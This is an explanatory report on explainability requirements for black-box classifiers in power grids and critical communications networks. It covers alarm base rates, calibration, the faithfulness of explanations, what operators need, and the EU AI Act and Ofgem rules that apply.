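# Explainable AI requirements for black-box classifiers in power systems and critical communications

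## Black-box classifiers in power grids and communications networks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a group of methods that explain an AI model's outputs to people. In power grids and communications networks, the demand for explanations centres on classifiers, models that assign an input, such as a voltage waveform or a traffic record, to one of a fixed set of categories. Typical outputs are "this grid state is insecure" and "this traffic is an attack". Many accurate classifiers are black boxes, meaning their users cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. An operator, the person who supervises a grid or network in real time, may then have to reroute power or cut off a connection based only on the label.

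Engineers and researchers have proposed four ways to deal with the opacity of these classifiers. Some keep the black-box model and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. Critics of that practice would instead use models simple enough for people to read. Others put less weight on explanations and ask for proof that the classifier performs well. Telecommunications researchers designing 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, want to build explanation into the network's automation. Which approach makes sense for a given tool depends a good deal on what it classifies and how long people have to question the result.

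The term "critical communications" covers the dedicated radio networks of police, fire and ambulance services. It also covers public networks that essential services depend on, since hospitals, banks and grid companies send much of their traffic over the same fibre and base stations as everybody else.

### What a classifier takes in and gives out

Power engineers classify disturbances in the mains voltage by their shape. Normal voltage follows a smooth sine wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. A sag is a temporary drop in the height of that wave, and a swell is a temporary rise. A notch is a narrow cut that recurs in each cycle, typically because of power-electronic converters. A transient is a very brief spike or burst of oscillation, such as one caused by lightning or switching. The label matters because it helps engineers identify the cause, and because these disturbances can make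 sensitive equipment fail.

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that classifies voltage waveforms. Its input is a record of ten cycles, or 640 voltage readings judging by the network's dimensions. Small filters, each spanning three neighbouring values, respond to local shapes in the wave, and later layers combine the strongest responses into a set of probabilities, one per category. The network is a function *f* that turns the readings *x* into *f*(*x*) = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ), where no *p* is negative and they add up to 1. The label is the category with the largest *p*. For example, the network might give a waveform with a dip in the middle a probability of 0.93 for sag, 0.05 for interruption (a near-total loss of voltage) and 0.02 for all other categories together.

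The network classifies a waveform as undisturbed or as one of 15 types of disturbance, including combinations such as a sag with harmonics (distortion of the wave by higher frequencies). Chen and colleagues trained it on 12,960 computer-generated waveforms. The basic version labelled 97.7% of the test waveforms correctly, and a group of five such networks reached 98.1%. The test waveforms were also synthetic, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy on real meter data, which contain noise and mixtures of events that a waveform generator may never produce.

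Network security teams use classifiers of the same form on traffic. Equipment at the edge of a network records each connection's port number (which indicates the type of service), protocol, duration, packets and bytes in each direction, and perhaps the number of failed attempts from the same address in the last few minutes. A neural network takes these values and returns two probabilities, one that the connection is normal and one that it is hostile. If the hostile probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the company, say 0.9, the system raises an alarm or blocks the connection.

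High accuracy can be misleading because hostile traffic is rare. Suppose that 100 records in a million are hostile and that a classifier is right 99% of the time on both hostile and normal records. It catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal records. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and someone has to investigate the alarms to find the real ones.

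The two tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the answer. An engineer can see a sag in a waveform, and the simulation behind Chen and colleagues' data sets the exact position of every disturbance. Traffic records are hard to judge by eye, and attackers change their methods to escape detection. The two tasks can overlap in a substation. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes detection systems that use both grid measurements and substation communications to distinguish a physical anomaly from a disruption caused by a cyberattack.

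### Other uses

Grid companies need to know whether the system would survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. Engineers can simulate these losses one by one, but this takes time. A classifier trained on thousands of earlier simulations can label the grid's current state "secure" or "insecure" almost immediately.

*Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults* (Martinez-Velasco, Serrano-Fontova and colleagues, 2025) divides fault diagnosis into three stages. Detection separates faults from other events. If it finds a fault, classification identifies the type, and location then estimates which section of line has failed and, if possible, the exact spot. Fast diagnosis keeps the transmission grid stable and shortens outages for customers downstream. High-impedance faults are among the hardest to diagnose, because a live conductor touches sand, asphalt or a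 tree branch and the current is too small to trip a fuse or relay.

In communications networks, a radio transmitter encodes data by varying a wave's amplitude, phase or frequency, and a receiver that does not know the scheme has to infer it from samples of the signal. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, count this task, called automatic modulation classification, among the main uses of AI in the physical layer, the part of a network that turns bits into radio waves. Mobile network companies also run anomaly detectors on figures that base stations report, such as dropped calls and traffic load, to find cells that depart from their usual pattern.

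### Control rooms, operations centres and the time available

Operators in a grid control room work in shifts around the clock. They watch measurements from a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which also carries their switching commands to the substations. They open and close breakers, instruct generators to raise or lower output, and approve the disconnection of lines for maintenance. Engineers support them by preparing studies. In telecommunications, the counterpart is the network operations centre, where operators follow alarms from routers, fibre links and base stations, open repair tickets, and pass difficult faults to specialists. Security analysts, often in a separate room, deal with hostile traffic.

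| Time available | Power grid | Communications network | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: a relay detects a short circuit and trips a breaker | Radio scheduling: a base station chooses which phones transmit next | Automatic equipment |
| Minutes | Congestion: relief for an overloaded line | Congestion or attack: rerouting or blocking traffic | An operator or analyst, often with software advice |
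| Days | Planning of maintenance and generation | Planning of upgrades and changes to settings | Engineers and planners |

The data come at a similar range of speeds. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* gives intervals of a fraction of a second for phasor measurement units (sensors that take time-stamped voltage and current readings across the grid), seconds for SCADA, and minutes, days or longer for other records.

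The time available for a decision determines who can read an explanation of it. Nobody can read one in the few milliseconds before a relay trips, so for protection and radio scheduling the reader is an engineer who reviews the event later. An operator with an overloaded line has minutes at best, and has other alarms to handle in that time. A planner has time to rerun the case by another method and compare the results.

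### What makes a model a black box

One cause is complexity. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their waveform network small, but based on the layer sizes they list, it still has more than 3,500 parameters. Anyone with a copy can inspect every parameter but still can't tell why the network classified a particular waveform as a sag, because the label depends on thousands of multiplications and additions.

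The other cause is secrecy. Stewart and colleagues describe three ways a grid company can acquire AI: building its own tool, buying a product that already contains a model, or installing devices, such as smart meters, that run models themselves. Smaller companies often buy, and they seldom have the bargaining power to make a supplier adapt the product. Even a supplier's model with only a dozen simple rules can be a black box if the buyer never sees them. Better explanation methods would help little if the supplier refused access, though better contract terms might help.

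An interpretable model is simple enough that a trained person can follow its calculation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, gives the decision tree as an example. A decision tree is a flowchart of if-then questions about sensor readings that ends in a verdict, such as that a transformer needs maintenance. Some earlier AI in the industry was also interpretable. Martinez-Velasco and colleagues note that expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules supplied by human specialists, were popular in the 1980s and 1990s.

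A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the model has given its output and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the waveform network has labelled a record as a sag. A second program can blank out each short stretch of the record in turn, rerun the network each time, and highlight the stretch whose removal lowers the probability of "sag" the most.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, such as the highlighted stretch, identifies what the model actually used. An explanation for a traffic alarm might cite a burst of failed connections, which any analyst would find convincing, when the classifier had reacted to an unusual port number. Xiao and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers mask or add noise to the features the explanation picks out, then check whether the model's output degrades. If the output barely changes, the explanation has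 probably picked out the wrong features.

The stability of an explanation is how little it changes when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. If engineers retrain the waveform network from a different random start, it may still label the same record a sag, but the highlighted stretch may move half a cycle earlier. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, since a method can highlight the same wrong stretch every time. It is also different from the stability of the grid, which is the grid's ability to return to normal operation after a disturbance.

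### How far such tools are in real use

In September 2024, six grid companies from Australia, Europe and the United States met and compared their uses of AI. Most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasts, according to *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* from AEMO, the Australian participant.

Forecasting still attracts much of the investment. A September 2026 report in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* describes work by Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power company, and Google on a new forecasting model. The utility's finance chief said that a one-degree error in the weather forecast can swing demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Demand forecasting predicts a number rather than a class, so success there transfers only partly to classifiers. Forecasters can compare a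 forecast with actual demand the next day, but operators can seldom check a label of "insecure" this way, because either they act on it or the feared fault never occurs.

Detection tools are also in service, mostly outside the control room. Stewart and colleagues report that utilities in California use sensors and AI models to spot abnormal conditions near power lines, and that a warning of high fire risk can lead them to switch off the line. They also cite Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. ERCOT's review lists two machine-learning tools the company currently uses. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices.

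Control-room evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from pilots and prototypes. At a webinar in March 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body funded by utilities, showed an early-stage application that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. The slides from EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) also include a prototype, similar to the waveform classifier described above, in which ChatGPT diagnoses a single-phase fault from a screenshot of a waveform. Stewart and colleagues report that California's grid company is piloting an assistant that sifts outage reports, and that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to support operators in real time.

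Opacity is only part of what slows adoption. About 70 executives and engineers from utilities, grid companies and technology firms discussed AI adoption at a private meeting in late 2025. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises their view that the model alone is rarely the limiting factor, and that data scattered across old and incompatible systems is one of the biggest barriers. They also wanted more caution with AI that affects operations than with office tools such as document search.

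The evidence is thinner for radio networks. Xiao and colleagues write that 6G is expected to use neural networks throughout the physical layer, and that work on making wireless AI explainable is still in its early stages.

In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the actual extent "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. A month later, Wilden (2026) found in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that inconsistent or unauditable outputs were holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most power companies would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had taken in, what it had done, or why.

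## Why operators ask for reasons, and what a useful reason contains

The usual argument for giving operators reasons has four steps. Operators are accountable for what they do on a classifier's advice. The classifier's average accuracy does not tell them whether a particular output is right. Classifiers are most likely to fail in rare or new conditions, when mistakes also do the most harm. Operators therefore need something to check each output against. Each step is open to reasonable objections, the most serious being to the last, because an explanation is only one possible check.

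### The operator answers for the action

Suppose a classifier labels the grid "insecure". The operator pays a gas plant to start up and orders a wind farm to cut its output. The wind farm's owner loses money and will want to know why. If the operator instead ignores the label and a line trips, investigators will ask why nobody acted.

Marot, Rozier and colleagues reported in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators at the French grid company RTE at the time looked for solutions mostly by hand, then tested them in a simulation tool before acting. An operator who acts on a classifier's label alone has no such test to point to afterwards. Marot and colleagues wanted any AI assistant to leave no doubt about who was in charge, and to be interpretable enough for operators to explain their decisions to others.

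Guo (2019) raised a similar worry about telecommunications in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, and warned that engineers were losing trust in network software as it moved from explicit mathematical models to deep learning. They could no longer tell how bad data or the design of a neural network affected a decision, and could not explain the network's actions to the public.

One objection to requiring reasons is that operators already act on things they can't explain, such as weather forecasts. The company can answer for a tool by showing that it tested the tool properly, and the operator can answer for following the procedure. In fast automatic systems, no operator makes the decision. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026), a white paper from the Swedish network equipment maker, recommends human approval for dangerous operations but concedes that this is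 impractical when a system works faster than people can react. In such cases, it suggests fixed rules that limit what the AI can do.

This objection moves some of the responsibility to the engineers who chose and tested the tool. They still need to know how it behaves, but they have weeks to find out. An explanation that appears for ten seconds can also make an operator formally responsible for a decision they had no real chance to examine.

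### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is real, which is ten times the share in the earlier traffic example, and that the classifier again catches 99% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 99 of the 100 real ones and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are real.

The general formula uses *p* for the share of events that are real, *s* for the share of real events the classifier catches, and *f* for the share of other events it wrongly flags:

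Share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut wrong flags from 1% of other events to about 0.1%.

The classifier in this example is 99% accurate overall, but a program that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. Overall accuracy also doesn't show that one label is much more reliable than the other. Of the 98,902 events that the classifier labels normal, only one is a missed real event. An operator can rely almost completely on a "normal" label but should doubt most alarms.

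A better number might remove the need for an explanation. If the screen showed a 9% chance that an alarm was real, operators would know how seriously to take it. A probability is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that about 9% of the alarms marked "9%" are real. Calibration takes some care, however. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of real and normal events, because real events are otherwise too rare in the training data. A score of 0.99 from such a model means that the record is 99 times as typical of a real event as of a normal one. In service, where the odds of a real event start at 1 to 999, this score raises them to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Without a correction, the screen would show 99% for an alarm that is probably false.

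Even a calibrated probability is an average over all alarms with the same score. An analyst can learn from it that about one in eleven is real, but not which one. An explanation helps with that only if real and false alarms tend to come with recognisably different reasons. Suppose that by reading the explanations, analysts could dismiss 90% of the false alarms while wrongly dismissing 5% of the real ones. About 94 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and the share of real alarms would rise from 9% to about 48%. If the explanations for false alarms looked as convincing as those for real ones, reading them would take time without raising the share above 9%.

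### Rare and new conditions

A classifier learns from past cases, so it has little relevant data when something rare happens or the system changes. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, saw a sudden change during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. Models trained on earlier years had learned patterns that no longer held. A gradual change can be harder to handle, because staff may not notice when they should retrain the model or switch to a backup.

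Walter and colleagues also describe a derecho, a long line of violent windstorms, that hit the region in 2022. PJM ordered one utility to disconnect customers as a precaution, because further failures could have spread across the grid. PJM faced 16 transmission outages and had to guard against ten possible further failures, but its tools and procedures were designed mainly to handle one possible failure and one overload at a time. Researchers later proposed a method, based partly on machine learning, for deciding how much demand to disconnect and where. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff suggested in an internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify the plan before sending it out.

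The derecho supports the claim that stakes are high in unusual conditions. It is weaker evidence that AI is especially likely to fail in them, since the tools that fell short were conventional. Human experience also has limits, and Marot and colleagues expected that operators' usual solutions might stop working as renewable energy changed how the grid behaves.

An explanation may also fail to show that conditions differ from those in the training data. Suppose a company trained a classifier on days when demand was between 30 and 70 gigawatts, and demand now reaches 78. A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, will still produce those numbers, so the operator may see a normal-looking explanation even though the output is a guess. A warning that demand is outside the trained range would be more useful, and the software can produce one without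 explaining the model.

### Something to check the output against

Control rooms already depend on a complicated program with a built-in check, the state estimator. It takes thousands of measurements, some of them faulty, and calculates the grid voltages that fit them best under the laws of electric circuits. It then compares each measurement with the calculated value for the same point, and the difference is called the residual. If a meter reports 310 megawatts on a line but the neighbouring meters imply 250, the residual is 60 megawatts. If that meter is normally accurate to within 5 megawatts, staff will suspect either the meter or the software's record of which breakers are closed.

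AI tools could include similar checks, such as a confidence interval around each estimate and the out-of-range warning just described. These wouldn't explain how the model reached its answer, but residuals don't explain the state estimator's answers either. Few operators could work through the estimator's equations, but the residuals help them recognize when to distrust it.

An operator can also check an output by other means, such as a simulation, a second measurement or a call to a substation. Network companies seem to prefer such checks to explanations. In *AIOps Network Operator Survey*, Brown (2025) asked 84 people at network companies how their companies were building trust in AI decisions, and let them choose several methods. The most common answer, at 58%, was to increase automation gradually, with human oversight and with digital twins (simulated copies of the network) for monitoring.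 Digital twins were also used by 55% to test changes proposed by AI before making them. The least popular methods were explainable AI and an AI "watchdog" that checks decisions, at around 30% each. Brown suggests that explanations are less attractive because they are subjective and complex and need extra computing power.

Simulation works best when the AI proposes an action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded part of the grid and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves, and they can judge it by its effects without knowing how the software found it.

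When a classifier labels a burst of connections an "attack", no simulator can show whether it comes from an intruder or a badly configured printer. The analyst has to examine the evidence, and a good explanation shows where to look first. If the classifier labels a power system "insecure", an engineer can check the label with a simulator if there is time to run it. Explanations are therefore most needed where an independent check is missing or too slow. Where a check exists, they may still save work by showing an engineer which of several hundred possible line failures to simulate.

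Every explanation gives operators more to read, though. Marot and colleagues list "information bias", the habit of seeking information that will not affect the decision, among the weaknesses an assistant should help operators avoid.

### What grid companies and their staff ask for

Tirupati and Fu (2025), two staff members of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, said in their talk *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* that the applications running ERCOT's grid and electricity market must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. Their reasons were keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications, data retention and risk management.

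Most of those reasons have little to do with what an operator sees on a screen. ERCOT runs a wholesale market, so its software affects what generators earn. If a generator disputes a price, ERCOT must be able to find the original data, rerun the calculation and get the same answer. Retraining a model makes this hard unless ERCOT keeps the old versions. The list covers ERCOT's applications in general, so Tirupati and Fu are holding AI to the same standard as ordinary software.

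In its August 2025 review, ERCOT wrote that adoption of AI had been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret. It said that power system experts rely on their own knowledge and experience, and hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot understand when reliability is at stake. ERCOT did not measure this effect. It also named poor data as a barrier and said that fixing it should be the company's top priority.

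Walter and colleagues list lack of explainability as a business risk of AI, and two of PJM's experiments show what it can mean in practice. After a market member's default caused large losses, PJM built a tool to flag unusual bids. A flag showed only that a bid or portfolio differed from the rest, which did not imply bad intent. Another tool identified changes in electricity demand as a storm crossed an area but gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM dropped it.

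A more specific reason, such as "This bid is 40 times the member's usual size on this route," might have helped with the bids by giving an analyst somewhere to start. It would not have solved PJM's other problems, including the lack of dedicated staff to watch the results and the lack of a procedure for following them up.

Utility managers want both reasons and reliability from AI. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* describes a panel at a 2026 industry conference that discussed AI for inspecting equipment for defects. The panel considered explanations vital because staff need to understand why the AI has identified a defect before they make an operational decision. It also said that field crews gain confidence from repeatable performance and value consistency more than perfect accuracy.

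### What network companies and suppliers ask for

In Brown's telecommunications survey, 39% of respondents said that automatic detection of network anomalies, a classification task, would be their company's top AI priority over the following 12 months. When asked for the biggest obstacle to using AI to monitor and repair the network, 37% chose the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, 24% chose "AI model accuracy, explainability, and trust", and 18% chose problems with data.

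The 24% is hard to interpret because the answer combines three complaints, so someone who only thinks the models are inaccurate would have chosen it too. Only 19% of the respondents, about 16 people, worked in network operations, so the results reflect the views of planners and engineers more than those of operators. Two software suppliers, Amdocs and RADCOM, commissioned the study and helped write the questions. The finding that explainable AI is among the least-used ways to build trust is still worth taking seriously because it is about what companies do.

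In TelecomTV's *Telcos & AI Report* (2026), 57.5% of the 260 industry respondents believed that nobody had properly addressed the complexities of agentic AI (AI that plans and carries out tasks by itself) for telecom networks. They may have had security, cost or control in mind as much as explanations.

Suppliers also have their own uses for explanations. Ericsson wants them first for its developers and testers, who use them to check that a model is correct and to find unusual cases where it fails. It also wants them to build customers' confidence in black-box models running in live networks. In one project, its engineers examined which inputs drove an energy-saving controller before it left the simulator, and Ericsson credits the explanations with winning the customer's trust for the move to a live network. These two aims can conflict, because an explanation can reassure a buyer, and so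 help a sales team, without being faithful to the model or exposing the faults a tester needs to find.

### Who reads the explanation

Arana-Catania, Sonee and Khan (2025) write in *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders* that most research on explainable AI ignores who is asking for the explanation. They distinguish network companies, legal authorities and end users, each with different goals and ways of working. Readers within a company also differ. At least five people might want an explanation for the grid labelled "insecure" at 5:40.

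| Reader | Question | Useful content | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time operator | Should I act on this, and where? | The feared failure, its location, the confidence and the main reason, in a line or two | Seconds to minutes |
| Support engineer | Is the model working as it should? | Explanations across many cases, and error rates under different conditions | Hours to weeks |
| Accident investigator | What did the system receive and show, and when? | The original input, the model version, the screen as the operator saw it, and the operator's response | Weeks to months |
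| Regulator | Does the company have the risk under control? | Test results, known limits and records of changes to the model | Months |
| Customer | Why did this happen to me? | The cause in plain language, and how to challenge the decision | Days |

An explanation that helps one reader can be useless or harmful when given to another. A support engineer may want a chart of 200 inputs, which an operator with an overloaded line has no time to study. An investigator needs the explanation the operator saw at the time of the incident, because if the company has since retrained the model, a new explanation may describe a different calculation. In network security, a company that tells a blocked customer exactly which features triggered the block also tells attackers what to change. It may have to give the customer a general reason and keep the details for its own analysts and the regulator. Regulators'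 powers to demand those details vary by country.

Customers and operators may both benefit from a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. The wind farm's owner might learn that the classifier would have labelled the grid secure with 80 megawatts less wind power on a particular line. The operator could use the same statement as a first estimate of how much wind power to cut, then confirm it in the simulator. The explanation describes only the classifier's behaviour, and the real grid may respond differently.

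### A checklist for explanations

These needs overlap with four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Tirupati and Fu presented in their talk. A system should explain its decisions, in a way its audience can understand, with an accurate account of how it reached them, and it should recognise when it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable result. For grid and network classifiers, a useful explanation has five properties:

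1. **True to the model.** The explanation is faithful. A plausible story about the event is not enough, because it can make a false alarm look real.

2. **In the terms of the trade.** An operator can check "the line from A to B would overload if the line from A to C failed", but not "feature 212 contributed 0.31". For its forecasts of large flexible customers, such as factories that can cut their demand on request, ERCOT's examples of explanatory factors are temperature, time of day, electricity prices and stress on the grid.

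3. **Contrastive.** The explanation says why the classifier chose this class and not the likeliest alternative. A voltage dip is a sag and not an interruption, for instance, because some of the voltage remained. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) introduced a method for answering both "why" and "why not" questions about software that learns by trial and error. Ericsson has since developed a method that can explain why a controller tilted an antenna up instead of down.

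4. **With confidence and valid range.** The operator sees a probability that matches the real frequency of such events, and a separate warning if the input is unlike the training data. The warning has to be separate because a classifier can give a high probability to an input of a kind it has never met.

5. **In time to act, and recorded for later review.** An explanation for an operator has to arrive while there is still a choice to make, and be short enough to read. The company also stores it with the input, the output, the model version and the time. Ericsson recommends keeping the training data too, where possible, so that investigators can examine it after an incident.

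## What regulators and laws require

Little of that checklist is required by law. The main binding text in Europe is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its duties for high-risk systems will apply to grids and networks from December 2027, and will cover only some classifiers. The British energy regulator Ofgem, a group of national cybersecurity agencies and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have also published advice. Companies can depart from it unless a licence, a contract or another law makes part of it mandatory.

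Rules also differ in what they require of a company. A duty to explain an output means giving someone the reasons for a particular label. A company can meet duties to document, test or supervise a classifier without giving those reasons, by recording how it trained the model, measuring the error rates and putting a competent person in charge. For example, New York's order that utilities file an inventory of their AI uses is binding, but a utility can comply without explaining any output.

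### Which classifiers the EU treats as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses. Point 2 of that annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system has no safety function if its supplier intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation or convenience. Suppliers therefore have some influence over the classification through how they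 describe a product, though the failure criterion limits it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules. They do not bind the courts, and they were still a draft in September 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the company using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience, so the same classifier can be high-risk at one grid company but not at another. Companies need not tell suppliers that they have this status and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchasing documents.

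Classifiers that only look for cyberattacks fall outside point 2, because Recital 55 of the Act states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, applies this to grids by excluding a system that monitors traffic on a grid's communication network and alerts security staff, provided the system is independent of the equipment controlling the grid. The exclusion does not depend on how much damage a missed attack could do.

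The examples for grid operation are harder to reconcile. The Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown. A system is not high-risk if it detects anomalies for an operator to check, or warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads. A classifier that labels the grid "insecure" could fit all of these descriptions.

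The Commission excludes the outage warning tool because it is one precaution among others, the grid can run safely without it, it takes no action itself, and a false warning does not create an outage. The last reason covers false warnings but not missed warnings. If operators rely on the tool, a "secure" label on an insecure grid could lead them to skip a precaution they would otherwise have taken. A company therefore has a good case for the exclusion if it keeps running its conventional simulations alongside the classifier, but a much weaker one if the classifier has replaced them.

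Telecommunications gets less attention. The only high-risk example for digital infrastructure is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Tools for managing trouble tickets, optimising a network or predicting its load are not high-risk, because the Commission sees no direct safety function in them. Applied to the classifiers described earlier, the draft gives roughly these results for a company that is a critical entity:

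| Classifier | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grid state, "secure" or "insecure", shown to an operator | Unclear | The examples point both ways |
| Voltage disturbances, labelled for engineers to study later | Not high-risk | The output only informs later improvements |
| Network traffic, normal or hostile | Not high-risk | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Substation events, physical fault or cyberattack | Possibly high-risk | The label may also guide grid operation |
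| Unusual behaviour of a base station | Probably not high-risk | Concerns the quality of service |

### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk classifier

Two articles deal with how well people understand the system. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the companies using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a supplier could argue that the clause does not apply to a classifier with no explanation function.

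Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account but doesn't specify any.

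Article 13 leaves room for two readings of what it means to interpret an output. On the narrow reading, operators need to know what the label and its probability mean, how often the classifier is wrong, and in what conditions its developers tested it. A calibrated probability and a good manual would be enough. On the broader reading, operators also need to know why the classifier chose this label for this grid state, which would require either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. The phrase "where applicable" gives some support to the narrow reading, since lawmakers who wanted a reason for every output could have left it out. Article 14's separate reference to interpretation tools gives some support to the broader one.

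Whichever reading prevails, a supplier can't substitute good test results for transparency. A high-risk system has to satisfy all of the Act's separate articles on risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and accuracy and robustness. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council list lack of transparency among the risks that the requirements address, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

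Article 86 comes closest to a duty to explain an output. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a company makes a decision about them that is based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. But the article does not apply to systems under point 2 of Annex III, and the Omnibus did not change that. A household that loses power because an operator followed a high-risk grid classifier therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

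The exception is easier to understand given the problem the right addresses. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the law partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision, citing a job application and a claim for public benefits as examples. Those decisions single out a person, who may want to contest them. An operator who disconnects a district to protect the rest of the grid is not judging individual residents. The exception is less convincing for a tool that chooses which individual customers to cut off, because those customers might well suspect unfair treatment.

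### When the EU duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those in point 2, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to any grid or network classifier.

Many classifiers will remain exempt after 2027. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market or in service by that date only if its design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to every copy of the same type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a classifier in November 2027, it can keep selling that model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the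 design stays the same.

The exemption could become a problem for models that need regular retraining, because the preamble refers to a "significant change to the design" and does not mention retraining. A company that updates its classifier every month with new grid data could argue that the design is unchanged, since only the parameters differ. A regulator could reply that the parameters determine what a neural network does. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid larger changes, such as adding an explanation function to an old tool.

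Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. Authorities presume that a supplier complies with part of the Act if it follows the matching harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Suppliers therefore have no official technical account of how transparent a classifier has to be.

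### Ofgem's guidance for Great Britain

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, published in May 2026, is good-practice guidance. Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for AI, and companies' binding duties, such as treating consumers fairly, still come from their licences and other laws. Ignoring the guidance would not in itself break a rule, but a company could breach its licence if a badly managed classifier harmed its customers.

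Ofgem wants explanations to be proportionate to risk and leaves companies to work out what that means. It recommends that they record the basis for AI decisions, where necessary in enough detail for someone to review the inputs and check the processing. Staff should also have a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong, biased or opaque. Ofgem does not think transparency necessarily requires a company to disclose proprietary code or data, so a supplier could keep its model secret and still provide much of what Ofgem recommends.

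In paragraph 6.16, on grid management, Ofgem notes that AI can influence what energy a company procures and how it distributes that energy to meet local needs. Companies have a duty to be transparent about the adjustments they make, so the AI's influence has to be explainable, again in proportion to the risk. The paragraph covers the AI's influence on an adjustment, not the model's internal calculation. For example, if a grid company orders a wind farm to cut its output, it could tell the owner that a classifier flagged a likely overload on a particular line, that an engineer confirmed it in a simulator, and that the order followed. This would explain the classifier's influence without revealing why it flagged the line.

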